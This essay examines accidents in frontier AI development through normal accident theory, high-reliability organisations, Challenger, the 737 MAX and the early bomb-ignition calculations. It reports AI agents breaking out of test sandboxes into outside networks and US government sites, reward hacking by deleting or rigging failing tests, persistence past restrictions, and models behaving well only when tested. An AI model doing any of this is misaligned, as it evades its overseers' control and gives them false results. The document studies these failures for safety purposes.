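# Accidents in frontier AI development: how they are anticipated and who decides to stop

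## What an accident in an AI development project is

An accident in an AI development project is serious harm, or a near miss, that the people running the project did not intend. The projects covered here build frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest general capability yet reached. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, run most of these projects. For years, most discussion of AI accidents concerned finished products, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. In 2026, several of these companies disclosed that models under test had broken into the systems of outside organisations, including the AI firm Hugging Face; KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* gives a dated list.

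Anyone who runs an AI development project, or judges one from outside, has to estimate the danger, set limits, test the model, contain the tests and decide when to stop. People in nuclear weapons, spaceflight and aviation have faced the same tasks for much longer, and some people who study these fields think that some accidents are inevitable in any complex, fast-moving system. The sociologist Charles Perrow called these "normal accidents".

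Accidents differ from misuse, which Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) define in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, as a user intentionally instructing an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent. The difference is whether a person intended the harm. In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) reviewed the 92 incidents then in a public database and found some malicious intent in 8, though 2 of those 8 involved only the behavior of software (a video-game AI that exploited a bug, and Wikipedia bots that undid each other's edits). That count is old and depends on what people chose to submit, so it is weak evidence of the proportions today.

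There is less agreement on whether the definition should include near misses. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared the definitions in use in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. The AI Incident Database counts "near harm", while the OECD and the EU's AI Act mostly require actual harm. California's SB 53 is between these. It includes a model deceiving its own developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, even if nobody has yet been harmed. Near misses are worth counting because the same fault can do damage one day and none the next, and the people who could fix it learn as much from either. Other high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

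### An agent with an impossible task

Most of the 2026 cases involved agents, which are models that take many steps by themselves, using tools such as a browser or a shell (a program that runs typed commands). Developers usually test agents in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate the model from other systems and the internet. They also train agents by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model is rewarded for results on tasks and the rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent.

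Suppose a developer gives an agent a faulty program and twenty automatic tests, with a reward of 1 if all twenty pass and 0 otherwise. Because of a typing error the developer has not noticed, one test passes only if the program returns 5 for 2 + 2, so the agent has no honest way to earn the reward.

A correct repair passes nineteen tests but fails the bad one, so it earns 0, as does a message pointing out the bad test. Deleting the bad test earns 1, and so does adding a line that returns 5 for that one sum. Over thousands of attempts, training reinforces whichever shortcut the agent finds, but it doesn't reinforce reporting the bad test. This is called reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task in a way that defeats its purpose. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrated it with an office cleaning robot that is rewarded when it detects no mess,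 and might therefore switch off its own vision.

So far the damage is a bad program and a false score, both inside the sandbox. It can become an accident in two ways. The model may carry the habit over to real work and delete a test that was guarding something. Or the sandbox may have a gap, which the model may use while looking for a way to earn the 1. Neither requires the model to be hostile. A persistent model is more likely to find and use a gap, and models have become more persistent. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, whereas a newer one often kept trying.

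### Does harm from a misaligned model count?

A model is misaligned when it pursues aims, or uses methods, that its developers did not want. The agent that deletes the test is misaligned in a small way. Researchers disagree about whether to call harm caused by misalignment an accident.

Amodei and colleagues describe an accident as a case where a designer had some objective in mind and the system built for it "produced harmful and unexpected results". They sort accidents by where the design went wrong. The designer may have written down the wrong objective, found it impractical to check the right one often enough, or had the right objective but trained the system on poor data or let it explore carelessly. Reward hacking belongs to the first group, so they count it as an accident. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, a 2024 re-examination, still starts from this definition, and matches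 three of the original problems to real cases to look for what the technical scheme leaves out.

Grey and Segerie (2025), in the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, instead use misuse, misalignment and systemic risk as their main classes. They treat accidents as a "risk amplifier" that makes every class worse, and count only harm that comes about without the humans or the AI realising the consequences. They take this definition from Shah and colleagues, who separate misalignment, where the AI system "knowingly" causes harm the developer did not intend, from mistakes, where the system does not know that it is causing harm. By 2026 some lists omitted accidents altogether. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), for example, names misuse, misalignment and structural risks as the common categories.

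Shah and colleagues separate mistakes from misalignment because the two call for different remedies. A mistake involves no adversary, so they expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged deployment, to work about as well as it does for human error. For a misaligned model, they borrow from computer security and treat the system as an untrusted insider, monitoring it and limiting its access. Tests are not much use against a misaligned model that can recognise them and behave well while being tested.

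That is a serious point, but the line is hard to draw in practice, because it depends on what a model knows. Shah and colleagues admit to a very expansive notion of knowing, one that takes in a learned "instinctive" bias. Williams and Yampolskiy say of a reward-hacking system that it doesn't "know" it is breaking rules and simply does what its designers specified. So the deleted test could land in either class. Grey and Segerie's own example of an accident has the same trouble. While training a version of GPT-2, an early language model, OpenAI researchers accidentally flipped the sign of the reward, and the model learned to write fluent text that was as offensive as possible. The cause was a human slip. Yet the model did what its reward specified, and that fits their description of misalignment just as well. (They do say that the categories overlap.)

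Some harm fits neither misuse nor accident well. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) added a third category, structural risk, for harm that arises from the incentives and competition around a technology. In such cases, changing one person's behaviour would leave the danger about as large as before. Their main example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, although commentators had first blamed its vision. Engineers had turned off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would look bad next to competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

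The Uber crash was still an accident. Structure explains why it was likely, which suggests treating structural risk as a kind of cause rather than a separate class of event. Misalignment can also be treated as a cause, alongside human slips and broken equipment. From here on, an accident is any serious harm or near miss that the people running a project did not intend, whatever the model "knew". Structural risk covers the pressures that make accidents more likely, and misuse is excluded. The definition does not depend on what the model knew because, when an agent turns up in somebody else's network, the person on duty has to decide whether to shut it down long before anyone can settle that question. Since the definition covers cases with different remedies, an account of an accident also has to name its cause.

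Calling something an accident does not excuse anyone. David Krueger, in the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), objected that the disasters he had in mind would be negligent and therefore not accidents. Rohin Shah replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. Shah's usage seems more natural for a technology that a company builds and deploys. But "accident" is the wrong word when a company goes beyond taking a risk and accepts deaths it expects. Grey and Segerie give the case of the Ford Pinto. Ford found out that a rear collision would make the fuel tank explode, reckoned that fighting lawsuits was cheaper than recalling the cars, and kept building them.

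### How harm can arise at each stage

By late 2026 frontier agents could do long stretches of technical work on their own. OpenAI describes runs that last hours, days or even weeks, and says that one internal model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story published by WPXI. METR's researchers attributed much of the speed-up to help from AI.

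A model of this kind passes through five stages, and unintended harm can arise at each.

Pretraining is the first stage and usually the largest. The model learns to predict text and other data. It takes no actions in the world yet, but it may become more capable than its developers prepared for. Grey and Segerie recount a 2021 contest in which professional forecasters predicted that the best model would score 12.7% on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022. The best model actually scored 50.3%. A company that had based its safeguards on such a forecast would be unprepared for the model it had trained.

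In RL the model starts to act, and errors in the reward directly affect its behaviour. The GPT-2 researchers were asleep while their model trained with the sign error, and noticed it only after training had finished. Exploration is also a hazard, because an agent learns partly by trying things. Amodei and colleagues point out that a cleaning robot may usefully experiment with mopping strategies but should never try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

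Evaluation means structured tests of what the model can do or tends to do. In some tests, evaluators deliberately ask the model to act dangerously against a stand-in target. If the test environment's isolation fails, the model may act against a real target instead. Meta disclosed its own case in August 2026 and blamed it on a misconfiguration during cybersecurity testing that let the model reach the internet.

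In internal use, the company uses the model for its own work, before or without public release. The tasks at this stage are real and longer than most tests. OpenAI gave some staff limited access to its long-running model and saw failures that its existing evaluations had missed.

Releasing an AI system exposes it to many more users and situations. Shah and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a power grid and, without information that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads the line and causes an outage. This could happen without anyone acting recklessly.

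Four of these five stages come before release, and in three of them the model may already be running commands on real computers. The safeguards may also be unfinished at that point, since developers find out what safeguards they need partly through testing. In an August 2026 statement quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, OpenAI acknowledged that the more capable its models get, the greater the risk in "developing and testing them internally".

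The risk process in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated May 2026, applies to models the company has deployed externally and only "in some cases" to internal ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since argued that companies should assess risk before each new training run and before internal use, as well as before commercial release, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

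### What "stop or continue" covers

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that company policies set conditions for halting "development and deployment". Those two words bundle together several decisions, which different evidence should settle and which a company can take in any combination. News coverage tends to blur them. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced a delay to pretraining, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* led with a pause in general release, which the Associated Press account does not mention. The separate decisions are these:

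- Whether to start a training run. Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, and said it would wait longer if safety progress by then was not good enough. Smaller-scale research carried on.
- Whether to run a hazardous test. Developers check for dangerous capabilities by trying to misuse their own model, so the test carries a risk of its own. Skipping it has a cost too, because the company then knows less about what it has built.
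- Whether to use the model internally, and for what. Anthropic said it would wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before applying it to research on more capable successors, as Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same.
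- Whether to release it. In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026).
- Whether to restart after a halt. When OpenAI paused training of its latest models that same month, it said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", a condition quoted in Boston 25 News' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. The company did not say what would make it confident.

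Restarting may be the hardest of these to judge from outside. Before OpenAI restored access to its long-running model, it replayed a small set of the sessions that had gone wrong with new safeguards added. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. But a replay can only cover failures that somebody has already seen, and failures nobody had tested for led to the halt.

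## How large technical projects drift into accidents

Replaying old failures cannot prepare a company for a combination of faults that nobody has imagined. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, Perrow developed normal accident theory, the idea that some systems will keep producing such combinations however hard people try to prevent them. Other researchers think that most disasters happen after people notice warning signs and get used to them because nothing bad follows.

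### Why some systems defeat their operators

In the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow (2001) starts from the premise that anything can fail, including designs, equipment, procedures and people. Designers know this, so they add backups and alarms, which take care of most single faults. According to Perrow, whether the remaining faults grow into a disaster depends on two properties of the system.

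In a system with interactive complexity, parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see directly. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so a fault in the first can appear as a strange reading in the second. By contrast, a breakdown halfway along an assembly line does not interact with a fault near the end.

The other is tight coupling. Steps follow one another quickly in a fixed order, with little slack and no alternative route, so a fault spreads before anyone can step in.

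A system can be complex or tightly coupled without being both. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so people understand a failure even when they can't stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since it can replace a teacher or reverse a bad decision. Nuclear plants and space missions are complex and tightly coupled.

Operators of a complex system need time to work out what is wrong, and tight coupling leaves them too little. Small faults are inevitable, and some will interact in ways nobody planned for because there are too many combinations to check. A plant with 1,000 valves has 499,500 pairs of valves alone. The operators see readings that don't make sense, take the event for something familiar and act accordingly. If they are wrong, the fault has spread by the time they find out. Perrow calls such an accident "normal" because it comes from the structure of the system, not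 because it happens often.

Perrow also doubted that one organisation could combine the central and local control that he thought a complex, tightly coupled system needs. Tight coupling requires central control because there is no time for debate and only the top of the organisation sees the whole system. But when a system is complex, the people closest to the equipment need to make the decisions, since they are the ones who can make sense of an odd interaction.

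Safety devices can themselves cause accidents, because each one is another part that can fail and interact with the rest of the system. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, give the example of the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Williams and Yampolskiy extend the point to tools that explain why an AI system has failed. A wrong explanation can delay the diagnosis, much as two conflicting pressure gauges added to the confusion at Three Mile Island.

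Dulac and colleagues call this kind of backup redundancy, and they criticize Perrow for treating it as the only engineering remedy. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen the coupling between its parts, none of which adds complexity. They don't have to foresee every accident either. A ship's designer can provide lifeboats without listing every way the ship might sink. Perrow did recommend simpler and looser designs, along with abandoning some systems altogether, so the disagreement is mostly about how often redesign will be enough.

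### Three Mile Island

Perrow's article *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) reconstructs what the operators saw. A faulty valve let water into the equipment that purifies the plant's feedwater, and the normal flow of water to the steam generators stopped. Emergency pumps should have replaced it, but somebody had left two valves closed after a routine test. In this make of reactor, the steam generators could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 in some other designs. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened to release it but stuck open, so the reactor was losing its cooling water.

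The control room indicator showed the relief valve as closed. The plant had installed the indicator after an earlier failure of the same valve, but it showed only whether a signal had gone to the valve, not whether the valve had moved. Operators could normally check the drain pipe as well, but the valve had been leaking for weeks, so they no longer trusted readings from the pipe.

Emergency pumps then began injecting water into the system. Pressure was low in the reactor core but high and rising in the pressuriser, a tank that regulates the pressure. The operators had no direct way to read the water level in the core, and the readings they had suggested that water covered it. They knew that filling the pressuriser completely could damage the plant, so they cut the injection to about half. The core then began to overheat, and more than half of it melted. Perrow thinks all of it could have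 melted if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not seen what was wrong.

Perrow counts four failures at Three Mile Island and says the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. President Carter's commission put most of the blame on the operators. Perrow answered that cutting back the injection of cooling water became an error only once people knew what kind of accident it was. His view is supported by what happened after the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, told plants with the same equipment to keep the injection running. Several months later, operators at another plant followed the new instructions, which proved dangerous there, and the manufacturer went back to something close to its old instructions.

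Other evidence supports a less fatalistic reading. In September 1977 a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators had made the same mistake. The plant was running at about nine percent of capacity, and they found the valve in time. An engineer whom Babcock & Wilcox sent to investigate wrote a memo urging the company to warn other plants. His superiors sent it to the customer-service division, which left it unanswered for months. When an engineer met the responsible manager at the water cooler and asked about it, the manager said something like "it's okay, no problem" and hurried off to a meeting. The engineer could not tell which problem he meant. The company did not send the warning until after the accident at Three Mile Island.

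Perrow replies that the industry had too many warnings to act on. Utilities were sending the regulator about 2,000 event reports a year, and this warning stood out only in hindsight. That explains why a busy manager put the memo aside, but it doesn't show that the accident was unpreventable. An engineer had identified the exact error and proposed a cheap remedy. A rule requiring someone to answer safety memos by a certain date might have been enough to prevent the accident.

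### Organisations that rarely fail

In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at Berkeley, soon joined by Karl Weick, set out to study organisations that could easily have had disasters but hadn't. They chose US Navy aircraft carriers, the US air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, describes the practices they found:

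- Decisions follow rank in quiet periods, but in an emergency they pass to whoever knows most about the problem.
- Managers watch the decisions of people below them and intervene only when something is about to go wrong.
- Staff train continuously, partly so that they recognise hazards they have not met before.
- Critical information travels by several routes. The carriers used twenty different communication devices.
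- People check each other's work. On the carriers a second crew member watched each critical task.

These organisations also avoid learning by trial and error, since a single error could be catastrophic. Weick argued that they learn from simulations, stories and imagined failures instead. If the Berkeley group was right, shared training and priorities solve Perrow's problem of combining central and local control, because they let people act on their own and still act consistently.

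Dulac and colleagues object that these organisations were safe because they were not the kind that Perrow worried about. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart and divide the sky into separate sectors, which makes the system loosely coupled by design. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its planes. The Berkeley researchers themselves described people with nearly full technical knowledge of their work, which nobody who trains a frontier model has. The objection fits Diablo Canyon less well, because a nuclear plant is Perrow's standard example of a system that is both complex and tightly coupled. Dulac and colleagues leave Diablo Canyon off their list of the cases studied.

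One aircraft carrier practice seems to transfer to AI development. Even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing, but no junior sailor can order a doubtful one to go ahead. An unnecessary abort delays a landing by a few minutes, while a bad landing may kill people. An AI company could likewise let a junior engineer stop a test but not order a doubtful one to go ahead.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The US nuclear weapons system looked like a success for high reliability theory, because it had never had an accidental nuclear detonation or an accidental war. Sagan searched its history for accidents and near misses and asked which theory explained them better. One night during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it, and set off the sabotage alarm.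 At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring caused the alarm to sound as the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

Sagan concluded that normal accident theory did better. According to Perrow, Sagan also added a political element to the theory. The many organisations inside the nuclear system protected their own interests, so training suffered and people often failed to learn from accidents. Sagan's evidence strongly supports the claim that a clean record can conceal many near misses. It is weaker support for the claim that accidents are inevitable, since the alarm error did not lead to a launch and the wiring was repairable.

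### Getting used to warning signs

Whereas Perrow described accidents that come as a surprise, the British sociologist Barry Turner focused on the years beforehand in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). He found that disasters had an incubation period, when small failures accumulated but were overlooked because they did not fit shared beliefs about what was dangerous. He called these "failures of foresight". In a passage that Roberts reprints, Turner writes that organisations coordinate by getting decision makers to "neglect the same kinds of considerations". The Davis-Besse memo was neglected in this way by a division whose usual concern was interruptions to service.

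The best-known account of how large technical projects drift into accidents is *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the American sociologist Diane Vaughan. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it.

The shuttle's design did not allow for any damage to the O-rings, but engineers found erosion on one as early as the second flight, in 1981. They studied it and judged it tolerable. They found more erosion on later flights, which also returned safely, and came to expect it. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. The people involved followed the review procedures and sincerely believed that the shuttle was safe to fly; they weren't hiding anything or trading lives for money.

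On one space shuttle flight, an O-ring eroded a third of the way to the depth at which it would fail, and NASA officials called this a safety factor of three. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all. Nobody understood why they were eroding, so there was no reason to expect the erosion to stop at a third next time. The joint had a second O-ring as a backup, which according to Dulac and colleagues made officials more confident about launching in the cold. Both rings failed because the same conditions affected both.

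On the evening before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, argued against launching in a teleconference with NASA. The forecast was below freezing, and they feared that the boosters' O-rings would not seal in the cold. NASA officials challenged them, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how the burden of proof had reversed by then. Engineers once had to show that a flight was safe, but now anyone who wanted to stop one had to show that it was unsafe. The engineers could not do that, because no shuttle had ever launched in such cold. Under the old rule, the same lack of evidence would have stopped the launch.

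Feynman also asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the shuttle. Working engineers said around 1 in 100, while managers said 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one.

The 24 successful flights before Challenger gave little evidence about whether the risk of losing a shuttle was 1 in 100 per flight, as engineers estimated, or 1 in 100,000. A run of 24 successes was likely in either case. Its probability was 0.99 to the 24th power, or about 79%, at the higher risk and over 99.9% at the lower one. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two, or about 1 in 68, which is far closer to the engineers' estimate.

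NASA repeated this history despite knowing it. Foam had been coming off the shuttle's external tank for two decades, and attempts to fix the problem had kept failing. In 2003 a piece of foam damaged the shuttle Columbia, which broke up on its return, killing another seven astronauts. Dulac and colleagues report that before the accident NASA had given shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down to an important construction launch for the space station.

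### A delegated inspection and a test that became the accident

Boeing built the 737 MAX in a hurry to compete with a new Airbus. It put larger engines on an old airframe, which changed how the aircraft handled, and added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down to compensate. At first MCAS was a minor system for rare situations. Barkett and colleagues recount that Boeing then gave it more authority over the aircraft and let it depend on a single sensor, and that an assessment found each change acceptable. Faulty sensor data triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. The pilots could not override it, and 346 people died.

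The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was supposed to catch this kind of mistake, but it had delegated much of the safety analysis to Boeing employees who acted as its representatives. It did this because Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft best. But the arrangement depended on trust built up over decades of mostly good results, and when some of the FAA's own engineers raised concerns, their managers overruled them. Delegation can work if the regulator keeps enough expertise to check the company's analysis and enough independence to reject it.

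The Chernobyl accident in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986 began as a safety test. The staff wanted to know whether, after a loss of outside power, a turbine that was still spinning down could run the cooling pumps until diesel generators took over. Grid controllers needed the plant's output and delayed the test by about nine hours, so it fell to a night shift that had not prepared for it. The reactor's power dropped far below the level in the test plan. The operators pulled out most of the control rods to raise it part of the way, and continued the test with several safety systems switched off. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, a flaw in the design of the rods caused a brief surge of power before the rods could slow the reaction, and the reactor exploded.

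The missed power level was a good reason to call off the test, but that would have meant another long wait, and nobody in the control room knew about the flaw in the rods. A company running a hazardous evaluation of an AI model can face the same choice when conditions differ from the plan. It's easier to write down in advance what will end the test than to decide late at night while it is running.

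Perrow did not regard Challenger or Chernobyl as normal accidents, because people had made large, avoidable mistakes in both. By that standard, the 737 MAX crashes would not qualify either. His theory of normal accidents therefore explains few of the best-known disasters, and drift explains more of them.

### The same mechanisms in AI companies

Barkett and colleagues argue that four mechanisms from this literature are at work in AI companies today. They add that most of these companies are about a decade old or younger. Unlike NASA and Boeing, which drifted away from mature procedures, AI companies are still writing theirs.

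Production pressure comes from competition between a handful of companies and from the rivalry between the United States and China. Barkett and colleagues say that this pressure has reversed the burden of proof, as it did at NASA, so that people who argue for caution must win the argument against speed. They cite research on the incentives in AI races, but no record of a particular release decision. Some recent decisions point the other way. OpenAI, for example, held GPT-6.1 Astra back because it fell slightly short of the required standard, which put the burden of proof on the case for release, as NASA once did for launches. But that decision came after the break-ins of 2026, and organisations are usually careful just after an accident.

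The second mechanism is false assurance from past success. When a model passes its evaluations and is used without incident, people become more confident in both the model and the evaluations. They then carry that confidence over to the next, more capable model. This is the O-ring argument again, though it may be weaker for AI because each new model is a different system, whereas NASA was flying much the same shuttle. Barkett and colleagues cite the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from an evaluation. The attack shows that the containment failed, but it is an example of false assurance only if earlier uneventful tests had made the staff less careful.

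Structural secrecy is Vaughan's term for the way the division of labour keeps safety information from the people who make decisions, even when nobody is concealing it. In AI companies, safety researchers, product teams and executives work with different information and for different goals. The evidence for structural secrecy in these companies consists largely of public statements by researchers who resigned, such as Jan Leike, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, all formerly of OpenAI. These are first-hand accounts, but people who resign in protest are not a representative sample of a company's staff.

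The last mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight. It is the easiest to check, because the safety frameworks are public. The same companies largely write the rules, run the evaluations and decide what follows from the results. Barkett and colleagues compare this to Boeing certifying its own aircraft. The word "erosion" fits Boeing's case better, since the FAA had real powers and gave some of them away, while AI has never had a regulator of that kind. The risk is similar, but the remedy for AI is to create independent oversight rather than restore it.

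The warning signs also differ. An engineer can take an O-ring out of a booster and measure the damage, but people may disagree about whether an AI model's odd behavior is a fault at all. Barkett and colleagues concede that this difference makes the comparison imperfect, and argue that it also makes drift harder to notice.

Perrow's theory also applies unevenly to AI companies. His chart classes research and development firms, like universities, as complex but loosely coupled, which fits training, since a company can postpone a run by two months. Agents working on live systems are more tightly coupled, because they can take many steps before a person looks. If a company runs many copies of one model, they all share its weaknesses, so a second copy set to watch the first may be no better a backup than the second O-ring was.

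### How far the comparison holds

The weakest point in the case for drift is the choice of examples. Barkett and colleagues picked three disasters that investigators had studied exhaustively, and they acknowledge that these show how drift works, not how often it ends in failure. Perrow complained more generally that when investigators find conditions A and B after an accident, they blame A and B, and nobody visits the plants that had both conditions but no accident.

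Suppose that 1 in 100 organisations will have a disaster, and that 90% of those show all four mechanisms. If 80% of the safe ones show them too, then finding the mechanisms in a company raises its estimated risk from 1% to only about 1.1%. If just 10% of the safe ones show them, the estimate rises to about 8%. These numbers are invented, but nobody has the real ones. A review that Barkett and colleagues cite gives some reason to suspect that the mechanisms are common in safe organisations too. It covered 33 studies in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, and found normalised deviance in every industry, including commercial aviation, which is extremely safe. Research on high-reliability organisations has the opposite bias, as Roberts acknowledges, because it mostly starts from organisations that researchers already believe to be reliable.

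Hindsight also changes how people interpret evidence. Not long after a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the company had a similar but smaller leak in West Virginia. Perrow recounts that federal inspectors had recently declared the plant there very safe, but when they returned after the leak, they found "an accident waiting to happen". An analyst who reads an AI company's old emails after a disaster will also be judging them with hindsight.

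Critics of Perrow also argue that no evidence could prove him wrong. Silvast and Kelman (2013) give two reasons in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* An accident may still come however long a system has run safely, and an analyst can draw the boundaries of "the system" so that an event does or does not count as a normal accident. Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, adds that the concepts are badly defined and that the theory covers a very small class of accidents. In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001), he questioned even the theory's founding case, and the Davis-Besse memo gives a possible reason to doubt it.

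Perrow sometimes made predictions. In 1981 he expected about sixteen more serious accidents or near accidents at American nuclear plants within five years, and he gave high-risk industries "another five or ten years of grace". Chernobyl exploded five years later, but by his own classification it was not the kind of accident his theory describes. He also cites a study of chemical plants that found ways to measure complexity and coupling and supported the theory. That version of the theory could be proved wrong, because it predicts that more complex and tightly coupled plants will have more accidents. The claim that an accident is inevitable, without saying when, is much less useful to someone deciding whether to run a test next week. Silvast and Kelman would still teach the theory because, they say, even if it is a truism, people keep building systems as if it were false.

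Barkett and colleagues face the same difficulty. They admit that their evidence can't show whether a company that rewrites its safety framework is drifting or has learned something. They also grant that people in AI worry about these dangers far more openly than people at NASA or Boeing did, but reply that awareness is not enough while the pressures remain. NASA's loss of Columbia seven years after Vaughan's book supports their reply.

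To tell whether companies are learning or drifting, they propose comparing every revision of the companies' published frameworks with a record of outside events. A learning company's rules should become more exact or stricter after new safety findings, while a drifting company's rules should loosen after a rival's release. The test is practical because the documents are public, but revisions will be hard to interpret when a serious incident and a competitor's new model come in the same month.

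## Estimating the chance of catastrophe before a first trial

NASA had flown the shuttle 24 times before the Challenger accident, and its managers still misjudged the risk. A new technology has no such record before its first trial, and a large enough accident would leave no one to learn from it. The people in charge have to calculate the risk instead. Physicists did this for the first atomic bomb and later for two powerful particle colliders, and they documented their reasoning well.

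### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In July 1942 a small group of physicists met at Berkeley to work out how an atomic bomb might function. Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski were among them, according to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023). Teller was already thinking about a larger weapon, in which the heat from splitting heavy nuclei (fission) would make light nuclei fuse. Nitrogen, which makes up most of the air, can also fuse if its nuclei collide hard enough. That year, physicists began to ask whether a bomb could start a reaction that would spread through the whole atmosphere, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

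Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the answer in a report for the Los Alamos laboratory, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. A fire spreads only if each newly heated region gains at least as much energy as it loses. In air, the gain would come from nitrogen nuclei fusing. The main loss comes from electrons, which give off radiation as they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes. If the losses exceed the gains at every temperature, the reaction dies out however hot the bomb is.

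Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse with each other, so the three physicists assumed, as a worst case, that practically every collision between two nuclei caused a reaction. This gave nitrogen a reactivity about sixteen times the highest value experimenters had found when they fired neutrons at it. The physicists also assumed that each reaction released a large amount of energy. Even so, they found that energy losses exceeded energy gains at every temperature. They also checked that hydrogen in steam from a heated ocean would not change this result.

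The margin shrank as the temperature rose, which worried them. At about 100 billion degrees, the losses were less than three times the gains. But a fission bomb would have had to burn more than a tonne of material with perfect efficiency to heat enough air to that temperature. The Trinity bomb, tested in New Mexico in July 1945, held about six kilograms of plutonium. In an even larger fireball, the escaping radiation would collide with hot electrons and draw even more energy out of them.

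In their 1946 Los Alamos report, Konopinski and his colleagues concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but that the argument was complicated and its experimental basis poor, so more work was highly desirable. The report came too late for anyone to use it to approve Trinity, but it records an argument that physicists had worked through earlier. Soon after the war, Bethe told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", as Time reported. Decades later he called it "simply impossible", in a reply quoted in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

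### Compton's "three in a million"

Arthur Compton, the physicist who supervised the early bomb work, supposedly put the chance of ignition at three in a million. The figure comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck wrote in 1959 after interviewing him. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Buck described it as a limit Compton set in advance, so that the project would go ahead only if the calculated chance was lower. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* instead presents the figure as the result of the calculation, and gives it as "slightly less" than one in three million. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calls the story apocryphal and gives the chance as three in 100,000, about ninety times the Scientific American figure.

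Whichever version is right, the Los Alamos report gives a ratio of losses to gains rather than such a probability. The ratio shows how wrong the inputs would have to be before the air could burn. To get a probability from it, someone would have had to estimate how likely an error of that size was, and there seems to be no record of anyone doing so.

### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected a yield of four to eight megatons, but it reached fifteen. Fallout spread over other islands and a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon No. 5, and one of its crew died.

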